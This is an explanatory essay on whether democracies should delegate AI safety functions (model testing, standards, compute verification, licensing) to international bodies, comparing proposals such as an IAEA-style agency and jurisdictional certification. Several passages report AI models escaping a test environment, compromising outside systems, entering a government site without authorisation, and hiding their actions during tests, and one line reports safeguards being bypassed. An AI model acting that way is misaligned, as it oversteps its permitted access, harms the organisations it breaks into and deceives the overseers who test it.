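# When constitutional democracies should delegate AI safety functions to international bodies

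## AI safety functions and who performs them today

An international AI safety body is an organisation through which several states share some of the work of keeping artificial intelligence safe, such as testing new models, writing technical standards, or checking how companies use their computers. Proposals range from a panel of scientists that publishes reports to an agency that could stop a company from training a model. A government that joins gives up some control in exchange for reach it does not have alone.

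That trade raises a particular difficulty for a constitutional democracy. Voters choose the government, but individual rights limit what it may do, courts can overrule it, and constitutional rules settle which institution may exercise which power. When an international body takes over a decision, national voters may be unable to remove the people who make it, and national courts may be unable to correct them. Deciding which AI safety functions, if any, should leave national control, and on what conditions, starts with identifying what the functions are and who performs them today.

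### Frontier models, compute and risks that cross borders

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so a frontier model of one year may be ordinary the next. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, often counted in total arithmetic operations. It appeals to regulators because it depends on chips and data centres, which can be traced to manufacturers and locations, whereas a training method is an idea that others can copy. This appeal fades somewhat as training becomes cheaper. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. Many others can therefore later afford a system that only a few firms could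 afford at first.

The same paper gives the usual argument that a purely national response is incomplete. People in one country can use a model built in another, and the effects of an accident or deliberate misuse can cross borders just as easily. A state that regulates its own companies strictly can still be exposed to risks from companies elsewhere. Ho and colleagues add that governments see a geopolitical advantage in fast AI development, which gives each of them a reason to regulate less than it would if its rivals also held back.

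In 2023 much of this was a forecast. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped an environment for testing their hacking ability and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations. A misunderstanding with its testing partner had left a supposedly closed environment connected to the internet. An OpenAI agent also entered an Australian government health website without authorisation. The Australian government had no say in how OpenAI, an American company, built or supervised that agent.

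These incidents show that the country that suffers the harm may have no authority over the company whose model caused it. An international body might not have prevented any of them, however. Anthropic's case came from a configuration mistake, which a competent national inspector, or Anthropic itself, might have caught.

### Six safety functions

Ho and colleagues list eight governance functions that might move to the international level. Some of them, such as building frontier models jointly or widening access to them, mainly concern the spread of benefits. Leaving those and safety research aside, and adding incident reporting, which the list does not name separately, gives six functions that bear directly on safety:

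- Scientific assessment: experts review the evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they bring, and publish their conclusions. Nobody has to act on the report.
- Standard-setting: a body writes down what counts as adequate practice, for instance which tests a developer should run, or what result should delay a release. A standard may be voluntary, or a law may make it binding.
- Model testing: evaluators examine a particular model, before or after release, to find out whether it has dangerous capabilities and whether its safeguards hold.
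- Compute verification: inspectors or technical devices check that the operators of AI chips and data centres use them as they have declared or agreed.
- Incident reporting: companies tell an authority when a model has caused serious harm or nearly done so, so that others can respond and learn from it.
- Licensing or halting: an authority gives or refuses permission to train or release a model, or orders a company to stop training one or withdraw it.

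AI safety functions differ greatly in how much power they give whoever performs them. A government can ignore a scientific panel that gets something wrong. But an agency that halts a model by mistake takes a product away from its users and may badly damage a company, and admitting the mistake later will not undo that harm.

### Companies, institutes and regulators

Companies do much of the safety work themselves and largely set the terms for outside evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes how frontier developers mostly decide what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public can read. Developers have reportedly withheld details of their models from outside evaluators and given them very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent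 evaluators work inside their labs with privileges like those of employees, but disagreements over what those evaluators may publish began almost immediately.

Governments also test AI models themselves. Britain founded the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It was the first government-backed body of its kind and, according to the OECD, the model for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an example of scientific assessment by a single state, draws on two years of that work to give the public an overview of AI capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. In more recent tests, Eastern Eye reported, systems attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid what they had done, all without being told to.

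The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at $10 million a year, compared with about £66 million for the British institute. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted at the time that CAISI had no permanent basis in law.

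Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements, and neither can forbid a release. This became a problem for Britain in the autumn of 2026. In September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had examined them. The institute confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about access, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also quotes him calling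 the matter one of "democratic power", because if the British state cannot control the technologies the country depends on, neither can the people it represents.

But keeping a function national does not automatically put it under public control. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified testing process. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the details in August but had not published them by 10 September.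 In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch an error.

Binding law is less extensive. The European Union has legal powers over general-purpose models. In the United States, states have legislated before Congress. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. A California law creates an official designation for verification organisations but does not require developers to use one. Some state laws also require developers to report critical incidents. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department, according to Kalkar and colleagues.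 Britain has no comprehensive AI statute, and in October 2026 its ministers were still considering whether to require incident reporting. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told ITPro that this duty might fall on operators of essential services, the likely victims, rather than on AI companies.

Compute verification hardly exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals are at a conceptual or early negotiating stage and rely on mechanisms, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough for governance. The nearest existing practice is export control. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but sales restrictions do not reveal how lawful buyers use the hardware.

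Export controls have also halted the use of AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models, so the company switched both off for every customer. Two weeks later the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks in the models and to tell the government about malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

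Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export control a blunt tool for regulating frontier models. It governs transfers across borders, but a frontier model stays on servers in the United States while customers abroad use it remotely, and it is unsettled what counts as an export in that situation. Still, within days the US government alone used export control to cut off users worldwide from two models, and it then chose who regained access to one of them first.

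### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The current US approach to the companies' own conduct rests on a voluntary text. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

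1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

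The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. No one can enforce these commitments in court. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, though the text leaves room for later legislation. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The problem of developers choosing and paying their own examiners therefore remains largely unchanged.

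The White House announced dates later, on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. A federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to report to the president at about the same time. Its charter reportedly covers whether AI labs should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches.

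The accord assigns standard-setting and auditing to companies and the auditors they hire, and gives no role to an international body. This is consistent with the administration's position in February 2026, when the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) referred to "the rejection of global governance". By September, heads of government elsewhere were calling for global governance.

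### Alternatives to delegation

A state that wants to keep its authority can act alone. National action is quick, as the June order showed, and voters know whom to blame for it. But it favours the country where the developers are. Britain, which is home to no major AI developer, could bar a model from its market but cannot inspect a Californian lab without the lab's consent.

Several legislatures can also pass similar laws separately, each keeping the right to amend or repeal its own. A bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons in September 2026 would ban AI systems capable of neutralising or circumventing human authorities enough to seriously damage national security. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed a ban. Both proposals seek matching action abroad, because a ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere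 free to continue. Under parallel laws, each government must also trust the others to enforce theirs, and each law needs a majority in its own legislature. The British bill lacks government support and, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, is unlikely to get much further.

A national body that other countries choose to follow might provide some of the benefit of common rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the American brokerage industry funds and a federal regulator supervises. Companies would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, doubt that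 allies in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would readily accept an American, industry-funded arbiter of international standards. They suggest reserving seats for allied governments. This would give those governments a voice in the body, but it would still be an American institution.

Informal coordination makes the fewest constitutional demands, because governments sign declarations, share findings and compare methods without taking on legal duties. The declarations' emphasis can change with politics. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 concentrated on safety, while the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, as MeriTalk reported. The national institutes do more practical work together through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Yet neither the network nor Britain's long-standing arrangements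 with the labs secured uninterrupted access to American models in 2026. Countries outside these arrangements benefit even less. Accascina, a former United Nations development official, asks why the other 191 states should not have the assurance that testing gives Britain and the United States. His count omits the institutes in Japan, France and a few other countries, but his point broadly holds for most of the world.

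## What it means to delegate authority to an international body

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define international delegation broadly. It happens whenever two or more states grant an international body the authority to decide something or to act. When national AI institutes compare their testing methods, they are not delegating, because each government keeps all of its authority.

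### The parts of the definition

The treaty that sets up the body usually contains the grant of authority, which limits what the body may lawfully do. The grant also distinguishes a delegation from a commitment, in which a state promises to behave in a certain way but gives nobody else anything to decide. Many treaties contain both. The first 71 articles of the UN convention on migrant workers cover what states owe these workers and their families. The convention then sets up a committee, and each state can choose how much of the committee's authority to accept. An AI treaty in which states promised to test frontier models before release would be a commitment. If it also created an office to receive and compare the results, it would contain a small delegation.

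The words "two or more states" exclude a government that hires a contractor or empowers its own regulator. They also exclude the earlier links in what Bradley and Kelley call a chain of delegation, in which citizens delegate to a legislature, the legislature to the executive, and the executive to the international body.

States can also grant an international body authority that none of them held before. Two states can set up a court to issue binding judgments in their disputes, for example, though neither could issue one itself. *The Myth of International Delegation* (Guzman and Landsidle 2008) questions whether this counts as delegation, because a state cannot hand over authority it never had. The same question applies to AI inspections. If Britain joined an international inspectorate with the power to enter data centres in California, it would gain reach there and give up only its sole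 control over inspections at home.

Other scholars define delegation more narrowly. Edward Swaine, whom Bradley and Kelley quote, counts only the authority to develop binding rules, with some legal effect beyond pronouncements. On that view, a scientific panel on AI would involve no delegation. Bradley and Kelley instead treat binding force as a matter of degree, because nonbinding advice can also put pressure on a government. In May 2006 the committee that monitors the Convention against Torture, which can only comment on states' reports, called on the United States to close its detention facility at Guantanamo Bay. The comment was not binding, but it attracted a good deal of attention.

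Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney offer a third definition, based on economists' principal-agent model. They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent, who then acts on the principal's behalf. This definition draws attention to agency slack, which occurs when a body acts differently from how the states that empowered it wanted. Bradley and Kelley's definition is broader in two ways. It does not require the grant to be conditional, since some grants are much harder to take back than others, and it includes grants to bodies that consist of the member states themselves.

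### Pooling and delegation to staff

Pooling is delegation to a collective of member states that decides by vote. Some scholars distinguish it from delegation proper, which they say requires an independent agent, such as a secretariat or a court.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) combines the two. All members sit in its conference, which can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, so a government risks being outvoted. A smaller group of states forms its executive council, and hired staff run its technical secretariat. These staff may know more than the states that oversee them and follow their own professional preferences. A democracy worried about authoritarian governments should therefore look first at an AI body's voting rules, while one worried about unaccountable experts should look at how the body appoints and supervises its staff.

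### Eight types of authority

Bradley and Kelley distinguish eight types of authority that states may grant:

- Legislative authority is the power to create or amend treaties or to issue binding directives. At the International Monetary Fund, members with 85 percent of the voting power can carry some amendments over the objections of the rest. The power to permit also belongs here: the UN Security Council can make lawful a use of force that the UN Charter would otherwise forbid.
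- Adjudicative authority is the power to decide disputes, with or without binding effect. The International Court of Justice rules on disputes between states, whereas the European Court of Human Rights also hears private parties against states.
- Regulatory authority covers detailed rules that implement, interpret or fill gaps in obligations already agreed. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can adopt binding interpretations of its agreements by a three-fourths vote.
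- Monitoring and enforcement authority ranges from collecting written reports to inspecting sites, and from peer pressure to sanctions. Some monitors only pass on information, while others may declare that a state has broken its commitments.
- Agenda-setting authority is a formal right to put proposals before lawmakers or to keep them off the table. Only the European Commission can initiate European Union legislation.
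- Research and advice authority lets a body gather information and make recommendations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does no research of its own but assesses what others have published.
- Policy implementation means spending money and running programmes, as the World Bank does.
- Redelegation is the power to pass authority on, for instance when the World Health Organization hires a charity to carry out work in a particular country.

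One body often holds several of these kinds of authority, and the boundaries between them are not always clear. Technical rules can go so far beyond the original treaty that they amount to new legislation, which some national constitutions would require a legislature to approve.

### Legal effect and independence

The type of authority does not settle how large a delegation is. Bradley and Kelley measure that on two scales.

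The legal effect of an international body's decisions depends on whether they are binding and whether anyone can enforce them. The Security Council has strong legal effect because it can issue binding resolutions and back them with sanctions or force. WTO rulings are somewhat weaker because they are backed only by the threat of trade sanctions from the winning state. The International Court of Justice issues binding judgments but cannot enforce them itself. A body gains a great deal of legal effect if national courts apply its decisions directly, as they do with those of the European Court of Justice, because the state's own institutions then enforce them.

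The legal effect of an international body's work can also grow after the original grant of authority. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN food standards body, issues voluntary standards. A later WTO agreement gave them presumptive force, so a state that wants stricter rules must produce scientific evidence for them. The European Union lost a dispute over hormone-treated beef under this requirement. Voluntary AI standards could gain legal force in the same way if a trade agreement referred to them.

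The second scale is the body's independence from the states that empowered it. A body is more independent when its mandate is vague, oversight is light, its procedures can bypass a member, its funding is secure and members face barriers to leaving. States can control a body through each of these features, but some states have more control than others. The United States has much more influence over the World Bank than most members do, so the bank is less independent of the United States than of those members.

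A body can rank high on one scale and low on the other. A panel of scientists may be almost free of government control but have no legal effect. A council may issue binding orders but have hardly any independence, because every member has a veto.

The same grant of authority also burdens some members more than others. Bradley and Kelley compare Iran with the Dominican Republic, which accepts similar nuclear restrictions in theory but has neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. A limit on training frontier models would likewise place a heavy burden on the United States and China but, for now, little on most other countries.

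### Hard cases

Bradley and Kelley think a G7 summit, where the leaders of seven large democracies meet, involves at most a minimal delegation. The leaders may reach agreements there, but they have not authorised the group in advance to decide anything. Guzman and Landsidle reply that, read literally, the definition does cover a summit, since the participants let the host plan the event and spend money on it. By the same logic, they add, states delegate to the International Olympic Committee the power to award medals. The objection is fair, and it shows why the two scales matter more than whether an arrangement is called a delegation.

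Bradley and Kelley argue that even the five permanent members of the Security Council have delegated the power to authorise force. Each can veto any resolution directed against it, but a permanent member that wants the Council's permission still needs the votes of others. Guzman and Landsidle regard the Council as a real delegation, but not for these five states. For AI, a state with a veto over orders to halt a model could block any order against its own models. If training required an international licence, a state with a veto could stop its rivals' projects but would still need other states' votes to get its own approved.

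Private bodies can also receive delegated authority. The European Union requires its members to follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board, which is independent and privately funded, and Bradley and Kelley class this as a redelegation of regulatory authority. If a single country wrote a private board's AI standards into its law, the arrangement would fall outside the definition, because only one state would have made the grant. It is less clear whether the definition would cover several countries that did so without any agreement among them. The board's power also depends on how the law is worded. A law that adopts whatever the board publishes in future gives it real power, but if the law copies the present text of a standard, the board's next revision changes nothing until legislators act again.

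In the last case, no state grants any authority. An American company that sends an unreleased model or its safety data to the British AI Security Institute does so voluntarily, and the institute belongs to a single government. This is not international delegation, even though information important to American security may leave the country. Britain also gains no right to the next model, as the interruption of its access in September 2026 showed. The two governments would be delegating if they created a joint office entitled to demand the data.

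### Where the AI safety functions fall

Bradley and Kelley wrote long before anyone proposed today's AI bodies, so placing the six safety functions in their typology requires some analogy. Most functions can also change type depending on what follows from the body's findings.

| Function | Type of authority | Legal effect rises if | Independence rises if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Research and advice | a finding triggers a treaty duty | scientists approve the text without governments |
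| Standard-setting | Research and advice if voluntary, regulatory if binding | a treaty or trade rule relies on the standards | a majority can adopt standards over objections |
| Model testing | Research and advice, or monitoring if it checks a commitment | a failed test obliges a state to block release | the testers choose which models to examine |
| Compute verification | Monitoring | inspectors have a right of entry and can declare a breach | staff can begin an inspection without a vote |
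| Incident reporting | Research and advice if voluntary, monitoring if mandatory | late or false reports bring penalties | the body can investigate and publish on its own |
| Licensing or halting | Legislative, adjudicative and enforcement | national courts must carry out the orders | staff can issue orders that no member can veto |

Voluntary compliance, vetoes, a narrow mandate and short-term funding would move any of these functions down again.

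Model testing is the easiest function to misjudge, because the same laboratory work can be research, monitoring or something close to licensing. It is research if testers examine a model to learn what it can do and then publish the results. It becomes monitoring if states have promised not to release models with a certain capability, and it comes close to licensing if no release can go ahead until the testers are satisfied.

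Arms control has close parallels to compute verification. Any member of the chemical weapons treaty can request a challenge inspection of another member it suspects of cheating. The inspected state must let the inspectors reach the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and the inspectors must be as unintrusive as their task allows. The state concerned therefore does not decide whether it is inspected. According to Guzman and Landsidle, no member had requested a challenge inspection by May 2003.

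The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, shows how a monitoring body can also acquire regulatory authority. Under its model Additional Protocol, a majority of the IAEA's board can amend the lists of activities and equipment that states must declare, and the changes need no further ratification. Guzman and Landsidle judge this a non-trivial delegation but note that a national security exception limits it. An inspectorate for AI chips would probably need a similar power, because hardware changes faster than governments can renegotiate a treaty.

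The power to license AI models and halt companies does not correspond to any single kind of delegated authority. A licence resembles the Security Council's permission to use force, because both make lawful something the rules otherwise forbid. Deciding whether a particular model meets the conditions is closer to adjudication, and stopping the company is enforcement. The body's authority also depends on whether its orders bind states or companies. If it orders a state to stop a company within its territory, that state's government still has to act and may refuse. The government has no such choice if the order binds the company directly and national courts must apply it.

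### How often states delegate, and how much

In *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, Koremenos (2008) studied agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's register of treaties, and found that almost half involve some delegation. The most commonly delegated function is settling disputes, which often goes to an existing court or arbitration tribunal. States turn to outside bodies more often when they have reason to cheat, when they face uncertainty, and when the parties are numerous or unlike one another.

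All of these conditions hold for limits on frontier AI. But Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, also reports that delegation becomes less frequent as the average level of democracy among the signatories rises. Democracies may trust one another's promises more, or they may guard their authority more closely, and the correlation does not show which. The sample is also old. It covers economic, environmental, human rights and security treaties up to 1986, and it omits the kind of informal cooperation that now prevails in AI safety.

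The problem a treaty addresses seems to shape what states delegate. Koremenos's later book of the same title (2016) finds that 63 percent of disarmament agreements give intergovernmental organisations a formal part in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Technical standards call for less central punishment. States may argue over which standard to choose, but once they have chosen, none gains by departing from it. This reasoning applies well to a shared format for incident reports but poorly to safety standards that are burdensome to meet, because a developer that skips a required test can release its model sooner than its rivals.

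*International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, by Awad and Riquelme, presents a formal model whose result differs from the pattern in the treaty data. In the model, states delegate only if their interests are sufficiently aligned and they are fairly sure of each other's preferences. The two findings may be compatible. Koremenos separates uncertainty about what other states want from uncertainty about what they do or how the world will change, and only about a tenth of the agreements in the 2009 sample are meant to resolve the first kind. The sample also includes only negotiations that produced a treaty. Governments that distrust each other's aims too much to delegate may never sign one, which is a real possibility for the United States and China.

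Guzman and Landsidle raise a more basic objection, that counting treaties does not show how much authority states have given away. They found that none of the nearly one hundred agreements Koremenos coded for the 2008 study let a third party make rules beyond those in the agreement. Seven let the member states do so collectively, and some of those may require unanimity. Guzman and Landsidle are arguing against the kind of critic Hathaway (2008) describes, who holds that international law takes authority from domestic lawmakers and gives it to foreign states and organisations.

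To answer these critics, Guzman and Landsidle examine the delegations most often cited as threats to sovereignty and find that nearly all are narrow, technical or easy to escape. Some treaties update their technical annexes by tacit acceptance, which means a new rule binds only the members that do not object within a set time. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances allows a two-thirds majority to adjust certain limits, but when they wrote, its members had made every adjustment by consensus. Only 65 of the 192 UN members had accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. After losing a case there over foreign nationals on death row, the United States withdrew from the protocol under which the court had heard it.

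This is persuasive as a description of what states had done by 2008. It is less reassuring about powers that exist but go unused, since a government that knows it can be outvoted may accept a compromise it dislikes, and the record will then show a consensus. The argument also relies heavily on the freedom to leave, which protects a member's sovereignty but would weaken an AI inspectorate if a state could withdraw shortly before training a model that the rules forbade.

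Guzman and Landsidle accept a few large delegations as real, chiefly those to the Security Council, the European Union and the European Court of Human Rights, which received 45,500 applications in 2005. They attribute the European cases to unusually close integration among the states involved and see no sign that others will follow. Giving an international body the power to halt AI models would also be a large delegation. The European Union is already partly such a body, because its member states have given it legal powers over general-purpose models that no wider international body has.

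## The international AI bodies that have been proposed or created

Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have proposed many international bodies that might hold some authority over frontier AI. The designs differ first in whom the body would deal with. Some bodies would examine governments and leave them to oversee the companies, some would send their own inspectors into laboratories and data centres, and others would build frontier models on their members' behalf. This choice largely determines how much authority members give up.

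### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states. This design, jurisdictional certification, borrows from the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering. It would work as follows:

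1. The organisation develops minimum safety standards together with national regulators.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
3. The organisation audits the state, looking both at its statutes and at whether its regulator can reliably enforce them.
4. Participating states refuse to import products whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to sell those states AI chips.

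As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that states license any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before training a model, a developer would tell its national regulator what methods, data and hardware it planned to use. Data centre operators would have to turn away unlicensed customers. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude models that a government built for its armed forces or intelligence services.

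States often enforce international rules weakly, because punishing a violator is a burden each government would rather leave to another. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state would have to write them into its own law to keep its certificate, so enforcement would be the default and avoiding it would take political effort. This stricter version would be harder to launch, and it could collapse if a few large markets left.

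In Bradley and Kelley's terms, the organisation would hold regulatory authority and would monitor governments, but it could not give orders to companies. This is formally a modest delegation, but a country whose AI industry depends on exports would badly need to keep its certificate, so its legislature would be under considerable pressure when it voted on the standards.

Trager and colleagues leave open whether the organisation would be a UN agency, a private non-profit body or a partnership of governments and companies. Private bodies tend to act faster but attract complaints about weak oversight. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages the internet's domain names, has faced such complaints for years. The governing board could be modelled on the IAEA's, which reserves seats for the ten states that the outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. Weighting votes by the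 size of each economy would also favour powerful states, as deciding by consensus usually does. Trager and colleagues accept some inequality between states because the leading ones may otherwise not join.

Letting governments oversee their own companies also protects secrets. Foreign inspectors who examined a leading lab closely enough to judge its safety would probably learn how it trains its models. Setting standards also puts secrets at risk, though less so. To set a sensible compute threshold, the body needs to know how much a developer can now achieve with a given amount of compute, and the states with the best algorithms may not want to reveal this. Trager and colleagues suggest that the body could sometimes consider a standard on a government's recommendation, without hearing the technical reasons. Parliaments in other countries might then have to pass a law that only that government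 could fully explain.

Small states may lack the experts to supervise AI companies. They could ask the organisation to monitor the companies for them while keeping the power to punish them. This would be a larger delegation, though each state would choose whether to make it.

Trager returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, after a year in which AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems. Trager (2026) sees little hope, for now, of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development, and proposes a standards body that governments could set up within months. A declaration at a summit or ministerial meeting would be enough to create it. The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

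The new body's standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and they might require companies to undergo outside evaluation. They might also allow AI systems to develop their own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the process. States would write these rules into national law, and the body would certify those that did. Members would trade AI technology only with states that met the standards, and some members could withhold important technology. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Germany supplies sophisticated optics, South Korea supplies memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply materials for making chips.

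Trager's body would not send inspectors into companies. Trager argues that it would only have to read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. The body could check the reporting rule this way, but part of the American system for testing models is classified, and reading a statute doesn't show whether companies report everything they should. To address this, Trager suggests that the body could collect data from the firms that supply computing power and, by agreement, from leading developers. It would then be monitoring companies as well as states, though remotely.

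Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. If the United States failed to qualify, members would have to give up American models or overlook the failure. Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. Even if chip suppliers do have leverage, this looks optimistic about the United States, whose administration spoke of rejecting global governance as recently as February 2026.

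A larger group of markets would make the threat more credible. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a column by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to jointly require AI companies to accept testing before release and independent audits as a condition of entering their markets. The governments would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and bring a common programme to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. This resembles Trager's enforcement mechanism, except that the conditions apply directly to companies.

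### An agency on the model of the IAEA

In *Governance of superintelligence*, a May 2023 post, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. Above some threshold of capability or compute, this international authority would regulate developers directly. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. It would focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Individual countries would still decide questions such as what an AI is allowed to say.

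This is more power than the IAEA has. The IAEA checks what states declare and refers violations to the UN Security Council, which might not act.

Trager and colleagues doubt that the nuclear model transfers well to AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would most need to inspect the states with the most advanced AI, whose nuclear counterparts the treaty largely exempts. Referral to the Security Council is slow and highly political, and the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. The nuclear powers share an interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The leading AI states also have some common interests, such as preventing a catastrophe, but each may see inspections as a chance to learn about its rival's companies.

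On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the United Nations in New York. Støre revived the comparison by likening the body they had in mind to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal itself, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is more cautious and asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to consider founding a new body "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

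"Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or giving states the tools to check on each other. When a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call governments together, but the text gives it no power to stop the model. Some news reports made the proposal sound stronger. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes an institution that sets binding standards and carries out inspections. Hindustan Times (2026) kept closer to the text, noting that the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

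Even the power to convene states could be considerable, depending on who determines that a model has crossed the threshold for a meeting. If the institution's staff could determine this through their own tests, they could bring a company's unreleased model before the world's governments. If they had to rely on information from the developer or its home government, the meeting might take place only when that government wanted it.

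The call assigns most of the work to companies, governments and regional organisations. It asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

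Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, and the others came from 20 countries:

- In Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye.
- Elsewhere: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

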